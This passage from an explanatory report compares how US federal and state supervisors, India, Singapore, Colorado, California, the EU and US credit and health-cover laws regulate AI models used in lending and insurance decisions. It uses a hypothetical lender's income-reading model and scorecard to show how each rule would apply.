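The OCC says the framework creates no new expectations. Banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank does not need a separate AI risk appetite, which is the amount of risk its board is willing to accept. Examiners should also adjust their work to the bank's size and the importance of the AI use.

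Morrison Foerster nevertheless considers the framework a useful guide to what examiners may look at. A bank would be wise to prepare answers to the likely questions. The framework sets no binding standard, though, so the bank can't know in advance which answers will be good enough. In the earlier test, the lender's guardrails missed 34 of 100 misinterpreted incomes. One examiner might accept that result because the lender measured it and sends risky files to staff, while another might ask the lender to stop using the model for income.

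### The state examiners' playbook

Many US banks have a state charter and answer to a state agency as well as a federal one. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the state agencies' umbrella group published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect AI. It covers generative AI, according to *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026).

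The 79% is a share of the number of banks. Most state-chartered banks are small, well below the $30 billion at which the federal agencies expect their April guidance to be most relevant. The OCC does not supervise them either, and its November framework is for its own examiners. For a small state bank that rents the same document reader as the imaginary lender, the playbook may therefore most directly indicate what an examiner will ask.

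States supervise nonbank financial firms as well as banks. By November they were making AI part of routine supervision for both and setting clearer expectations for how firms document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). If the lender were an online finance company without a bank charter, a state examiner would be more likely than a federal one to ask for its records.

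### India's broader definition

India's central bank defines a model in nearly the opposite way. The Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, a consultation draft from June 2026, covers any system that processes data with statistical, mathematical or other techniques, including AI, and produces results used in business decisions. It explicitly includes "decision-based rules" and other tools that materially affect decisions, whether or not a bank considers them models.

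The US agencies exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic from their definition of a model, but in the Indian draft's example, a spreadsheet that calculates loan prices becomes a model once the bank uses it to set customers' interest rates. By the Indian test, every part of the lender's system in the earlier table would probably count as a model, including the bankruptcy rule.

The draft has no minimum size. It applies to commercial banks, rural co-operative banks and non-bank finance companies alike, although each should match its effort to its size and risks. A bank would have to:

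- validate every model independently before and after launch, even if the vendor has certified it;
- get approval from the board's risk committee for high-risk models;
- give every third-party model extra oversight from that committee, whatever its risk;
- keep retired models in its inventory for at least ten years.

For generative models, the draft calls for limits that reduce hallucinations, particularly where outputs affect customers or decisions. Similar inputs should not produce unexplained differences in output, and customers using a chatbot should be able to ask for a person. The draft also calls for banks to consider automation bias and decision fatigue among reviewers, and to review overrides. Those provisions are consistent with the evidence that people often approve a model's mistakes.

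The broad definition would give the lender six or seven models to list and validate, where a US bank might count one or two. Its validators could spend days on code that subtracts one number from another while nobody studies the misread incomes. The draft ranks models by risk to try to prevent this. Low complexity should not offset high importance in the ranking, so a simple rule that refuses thousands of people would still get close attention.

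Outside suppliers may be a bigger problem. Contracts should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model, and give both the bank and its supervisor the right to audit. If the provider doesn't disclose enough, the bank should reduce the risk, for example by limiting its use of the model. A rural co-operative bank has little power to negotiate such terms with a company like OpenAI or Google. It might have to use the model only for minor tasks, or buy access through a larger firm that can get those terms.

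The final version may differ from the draft, and the Reserve Bank of India may add further requirements for AI models later.

### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's guidelines, unlike India's, are final. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued them on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Respondents to an earlier public consultation supported broad principles applied in proportion to risk. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists clear accountability and risk management throughout an AI system's life among the main expectations.

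According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, requirements for oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those for life-cycle controls and staff capability start a year later. Boards therefore have to answer for AI risk a year before the more detailed controls are due. A bank that waited until 2028 to test its document reader would leave its board with little evidence about the reader's risks until then.

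CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them. The lender could not blame its model provider for an invented employer's letter. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, MAS released a toolkit with case studies in March 2026. Firms can find practical methods there or in the Singapore banks' own handbook, described earlier.

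| Text | Status | Generative models | Firms | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2026 | Final | Excluded | Mainly banks with over $30 billion | No enforceable standards |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Issued, with regular updates planned | Main subject | Banks the OCC supervises | No new expectations |
| Indian guidance, June 2026 | Consultation draft | Included | Banks of all sizes and many other lenders | Principles that firms should apply |
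| Singapore guidelines, October 2026 | Final, in effect from October 2027 | Included | All financial institutions | Supervisory expectations |

### Flexibility or a gap

Supporters of the US approach argue that the older rules suit generative AI poorly. Regulators wrote SR 11-7 for models whose estimates a bank could compare with outcomes, and a summary of a bank statement is not an estimate. The American Bankers Association, the main industry group, welcomed the April guidance because it leaves room for responsible innovation. The OCC (2026) described it as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. The critical article in American Banker concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing careful use of them.

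The speed at which AI changes is another argument for flexibility. The 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, and detailed rules for the generative models of 2023 would already be out of date. The OCC issued its framework less than seven months after the April guidance and can revise it without writing a new regulation. Other supervisors have also postponed some of the hardest questions. MAS, for example, plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for agents.

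Critics reply that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. The same American Banker article, published before the OCC's November framework, predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its generative models and who challenges the results. It also doubts that calling a document guidance determines how binding it is. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although the agencies had issued it as guidance.

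Agents strengthen the critics' case because when one agent's output becomes another's input, a mistake can spread through a process whose parts have separate owners but which nobody oversees as a whole. According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, the federal agencies had excluded agentic AI from their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

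A bank may also have to bear most of the cost of a mistake. Since 1 January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. American Banker adds that vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the bank pays its vendor $5,000 a month, the vendor would owe at most $60,000. A faulty update that produced 150 bad files would do $300,000 of damage, using the earlier figure of $2,000 per file, which includes harm to applicants.

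Harker (2026) takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, accepting that federal guidance stopped short of rules but arguing that examiners already have some tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely. The November framework supports this view, since it mostly extends familiar checks on vendors, testing and accountability to new systems.

Whether those tools are enough depends on the kind of harm. An examiner who can act only on illegal or unsafe practices is most likely to notice errors that threaten the bank. At $200 each, the lender's 200 bad files a month would cost it $480,000 a year. That is less than 0.002% of $30 billion in assets, so the errors could continue for years without endangering the bank. The April guidance defines model risk in terms of "adverse financial consequences", but wrongly refusing someone a loan barely affects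 the bank's accounts.

The OCC's framework partly corrects this because it lets a bank consider the effect on customers. The Indian draft goes further and states that a bank should not use any model that harms consumers, but it doesn't define harm, and even a good scorecard refuses some people who would have repaid. A stricter standard for banks' models would help applicants mainly by making someone independent look for these errors before launch. After a refusal, applicants rely mostly on laws on explaining decisions and hearing appeals.

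## What the laws on automated decisions require

Unlike bank guidance, a statute gives the applicant a right or exposes the lender to a penalty. Several recent statutes apply only if software has enough influence on a decision, and legislators have defined "enough" in different ways. Colorado's test is whether the software's output affected the outcome. In California and under EU data protection law, the test depends more on whether a person took a real part in the decision. The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. US credit law has no influence test, and a lender must give reasons for a refusal no matter how it made the decision.

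### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, in areas including lending, insurance, employment, housing and health care. It replaced a broader 2024 law on "high-risk" AI that never took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could still delay the new law.

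The law covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about someone. Its duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet that test, the output must be "a non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. "Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" don't count.

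The imaginary lender's scorecard meets both conditions because the score largely determines who gets a loan. The lender therefore has duties under this law even if its generative model never recommends anything.

It is less clear whether the law also covers the document reader. One exclusion covers tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". Most of the lender's extracted figures go straight to the scorecard, so this exclusion doesn't fit. Another covers narrow data-processing functions that neither generate an inference about a consumer nor materially influence a decision. Copying a deposit from a bank statement might qualify, but deciding that a brother's $900 transfer is income looks more like a classification, and it can move a score by 30 points. The lender would have a better claim to this exclusion if the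 model only transcribed transactions and ordinary code decided which ones were wages.

A separate exclusion covers chatbots that give consumers information, as long as they are not intended for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using them to make such decisions. The lender's public chatbot could qualify if the lender writes such a policy.

For covered tools, the main duties are these:

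| When | What the lender owes |
|---|---|
| Before the decision | A clear notice that it uses the technology, for which a prominent link or posting is enough |
| Within 30 days of a refusal or materially worse terms | A plain description of the decision and the tool's role, an explanation of the applicant's rights, and a simple way to ask for more |
| If the applicant asks for more | The tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used |
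| If the applicant challenges the result | Instructions for obtaining and correcting the data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| For three years after the decision | Records that show compliance |

The right to correct covers facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the model left out an applicant's second wage, she can have her income corrected and the decision reconsidered, but she can't demand extra points because she thinks the scorecard is too harsh. The right arises only after an adverse outcome, so it doesn't help a borrower who got a loan she can't afford because her income was overstated.

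The definition of "meaningful human review" requires the reviewer to have training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the output's limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, which at this lender means opening the bank statements, and must not "default to the system output".

Developers have to document a tool's intended uses, known limitations and training data, but only if they marketed, configured, contracted or licensed it for consequential decisions. A company that rents out a general-purpose model may therefore not have to give the lender this documentation unless the contract mentions loan applications. The lender should get that use written into the contract. It can't use the contract to pass on all its legal risk, because the law voids clauses that indemnify a developer or deployer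 for its own unlawful discrimination.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and applicants get no new right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a firm 60 days to fix a fixable violation, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most organisations covered by the health privacy law HIPAA are exempt, except in employment decisions.

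### Proving that a recommendation didn't matter

The statute leaves it to the attorney general to clarify how much influence is material. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (August 2026) offered two standards. Under Standard 1, an output would be exempt only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Standard 2 would also exempt an output that was not a substantial factor, for example because independent evidence played a significantly larger role.

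Both presumed that a score or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. The firm could rebut this with evidence. Under Standard 1, that could be a judgement the reviewer recorded before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, it was evidence that the reviewer examined substantial other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide.

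The department chose Standard 2 in its October draft, according to Crenshaw's (2026) submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that on 19 November the attorney general adopted final rules that presume influence when the deployer reviewed the output before or during the decision.

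Crenshaw objects that the October presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a reviewer independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool. Suppose the lender's model recommends 3,000 refusals a month. Underwriters would refuse 2,700 of those applicants without the recommendations and 2,940 with them. The presumption would cover all 2,940 cases, although the model changed the outcome in only about 240.

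But nothing in an individual file shows whether it is one of the 240, and only the lender can find out how many there are, by withholding recommendations from a random sample. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the lender. Standard 2 is weaker in the evidence it accepts as a rebuttal. An underwriter could have the authority, understand lending, read the bank statements and still have refused because of the recommendation. The lender might therefore rebut the presumption in all 2,940 cases, including the 240 in which the model changed the decision.

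The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged the department in a joint submission to strengthen the rules.

In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that firms complete a review within 45 days and give written reasons specific to the applicant's evidence. A firm claiming that a review was not commercially reasonable would have to prove it, taking account of factors such as cost, the harm to the applicant and the firm's size. If 5% of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants asked for a review and each took half an hour, the reviews would take 75 hours a month. A lender of this size would struggle to prove that this was not commercially reasonable.

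In one example in the August draft, a shop refuses a customer a credit card, and the review ends once the reviewer confirms that the tool worked properly and the customer's credit score was too low. Such a review would work badly for this lender, because its scorecard also works properly when it receives a false income. An applicant who pointed out that her second wage was missing could get the decision rerun, but one who only objected to the result might not. The draft would also have barred automated tools from assisting in the review. This would have prevented a reviewer from deferring to the same model twice, but it would also have removed help with searching long documents, which made reviewers more accurate in the debt collection trial described earlier.

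Crenshaw considers the October version of these review rules more prescriptive than the statute. The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw notes that this statement doesn't bind future decisions.

### California's test of human involvement

California's regulations on automated decisions, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to technology that processes personal information to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, called Colorado's threshold "significantly lower" and wanted Colorado's rules tightened.

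Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that technology substantially replaces a person when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

A bank could therefore take a recommendation system outside California's rules by assigning it a competent reviewer, but Colorado's rules would still apply. The lender's scorecard usually rejects applicants without human involvement, so it meets California's definition more clearly than a model that advises an underwriter.

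Businesses with a covered system must explain it before they use it, including the categories of personal information that affect the output and what any human reviewer does. With some exceptions, they must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Applicants can ask how the system used their information and what output it produced. Colorado requires less in advance, and most of its disclosures come after a refusal.

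The California rules also reach fewer firms and decisions. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado sets no minimum size. California's rules concern the provision or denial of a service, while Colorado's can also cover a price so unfavourable that it limits access.

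The regulations leave a larger gap for consumer lenders, because California's privacy law exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That includes most of what people submit when they apply for a personal loan. The regulations may therefore matter more to a lender when it screens job applicants than when it screens borrowers.

### Scores that others rely on in the EU

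Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. A firm may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

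The word "solely" appears to let a firm avoid the rule by adding an employee who accepts every score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only supplied information.

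The court rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. If the argument had succeeded, neither company would have owed her an explanation of the score, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

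The ruling concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't directly settle the case of a language model and an underwriter at the same lender, but its reasoning is still relevant. EU data protection authorities consider human involvement genuine only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An underwriter who accepts 98% of recommendations might be meeting this standard with a very good model, or might be approving them unread. To show which, the lender would need evidence beyond the acceptance rate, such as the underwriter's results on files with planted errors.

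A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what explanation a person is owed. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might be enough. The lender can easily do this with its scorecard. The applicant with the $900 transfer scored 150 on her true income, and the lender could tell her that debt payments of 40% of income or less would have raised her score to 180, above the cut-off of 160. A language model could write a similar sentence about its own recommendation, but the lender would have to rerun the model with the changed figure to check whether it was true.

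### The AI Act's high-risk class

The AI Act adds requirements for the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A model that recommends refusing a loan because of the applicant's finances is therefore high-risk.

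The lender's scorecard probably belongs there too, although some lenders argue that a simple statistical scorecard is not an AI system under the Act. Their argument is strongest for rules that people wrote entirely by hand, but this lender derived its scorecard's points from past loans.

A listed system is excluded from the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Colorado's law uses almost the same words, but the Act ties them to particular kinds of task, including narrow procedural tasks and tasks that only prepare for an assessment. The Act's recitals give the example of a system that turns unstructured data into structured data, which is close to what the document reader does.

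The reader's errors flip about 111 decisions a month near the cut-off, so it is still uncomfortable to call the reader immaterial. A provider that claims the exception must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market, and the document should include those flips. The exception also never applies to a system that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their economic situation or reliability. The reader could therefore lose the exception if its summary described an applicant as "financially overstretched", a phrase the lender doesn't need.

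For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", keep logs, and tell applicants that it uses the system. Lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system. A person refused because of the system's output can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

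A lender can have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. If it takes a general-purpose model not intended for credit assessment and configures it to recommend refusals, it has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it only rewrote a few lines of system instructions. The lender would then have to produce the documentation and complete the conformity assessment. The company that trained the model must cooperate, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change.

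These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, shows that the regulation also simplifies documentation for smaller companies. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the regulation doesn't suspend obligations that already apply, including those for general-purpose models. The GDPR is also unaffected, so a refused applicant in the EU can still contest an automated decision.

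### Specific reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

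If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to identify the credit bureau and explain how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The lender must disclose any credit score it used.

For the scorecard, code can compute the reasons for a refusal from the applicant's points. If the underwriter relied on a model's recommendation to refuse, the lender may have no reliable way to find out which reasons to give. "The model recommended refusal" is no more specific than "you failed our internal standards". The model's written rationale is specific but may not give the real cause of the recommendation, as in the dental hygienist example.

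The CFPB stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender must give accurate reasons even when it uses a complex algorithm, and that ticking the closest reason on a sample form is not enough if it isn't the true one. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. A lender should therefore base its procedures on Regulation B and its official commentary rather than on any circular, because the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from those texts and doesn't depend on the bureau's guidance.

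Fair-lending rules have changed more. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, the OCC stopped examining banks for it that July, and in November the CFPB proposed removing the principle from Regulation B. If the lender's document reader misread Spanish payslips more often than English ones, the disparity would be unintentional, so a federal examiner would now be less likely to pursue it.

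State law can still apply to such cases. Colorado's new statute preserves liability under the state's anti-discrimination laws, and complying with the statute is no defence to a claim under those laws. Applicants in other states may have similar claims, so the lender has reason to compare error rates across groups.

A Colorado lender can satisfy both federal and state law with one letter if the federal notice also contains the state disclosures, including how to obtain the data and request a review. These additions could help the applicant whose second wage went missing. A federal letter might tell her only that her debt payments were too high for her income, but the data she can request under Colorado law should show which income the lender used.

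### Refusals of medical cover

Some health insurance laws allow only a clinician to refuse care. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. Software can still help with the review, but it must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just group data.

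Other states set different limits. Texas bars companies that review requests for care from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review a denial personally and exercise independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. In Medicare Advantage, a physician or other appropriate professional with relevant expertise must review a refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

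These rules let an insurer automate approvals much more freely than refusals, which matches what insurers reported in the state regulators' survey. This difference makes sense where a wrong refusal can harm a patient's health and a wrong approval mostly costs money. It would suit lending less well, because a wrong approval can leave a borrower with a debt they cannot repay.

The laws also leave unclear when a recommendation amounts to a determination. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 requests into 900 approvals and 100 that need a physician. The physician makes every refusal, but the model's sorting determines which patients could be refused, and its summary may affect what the physician notices. In Texas, the words "in part" might cover that influence. Elsewhere, the insurer's main protection is a record that the physician read the clinical file.

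### The lender under each test

The table compares two designs for the same refused applicant. In the first, the generative model extracts figures and the scorecard decides without a person. In the second, the model reads the whole folder and recommends refusal, and an underwriter decides. For this comparison, the lender is assumed to do business in each place listed. The classifications are interpretations. The last row applies the same two designs to a hypothetical health plan.

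| Law | Model extracts, scorecard decides | Model recommends, underwriter decides |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Covers the scorecard, and probably the reader when it classifies income | Covers the model, unless the lender shows that other evidence mattered much more |
| California's regulations, where the financial data exemption doesn't apply | Cover the decision, because no person is involved | Don't cover it if the underwriter can interpret, analyse and overrule the output |
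| GDPR Article 22 | Applies, with a right to human intervention | Applies if the underwriter's part is a formality |
| AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Scorecard probably high-risk; reader probably exempt unless it profiles | High-risk, and the lender may become the provider |
| US credit law | Requires reasons, which code can compute from the points | Requires the same reasons, which the lender may be unable to establish |
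| Laws on medical cover | Bar the refusal until a clinician decides | Allow it in some states if the clinician judges independently; Texas may bar it |

Adding an underwriter helps most under California's regulations and the GDPR, but weakens the lender's position under US credit law if the underwriter relies on a recommendation nobody can explain. Keeping the scorecard makes the reasons easy to compute but leaves the decision fully automated.

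The lender can reduce this conflict by keeping the scorecard and offering every refused applicant a review by someone who reads the original documents. The reviewer should see the extracted income beside the bank statement and be able to correct it and rerun the score. This would meet much of what Colorado and the GDPR require after a refusal, and the reasons for refusal would still come from the scorecard's points. A review after refusal would not meet the medical rules, which require a clinician to decide before the patient receives a refusal.
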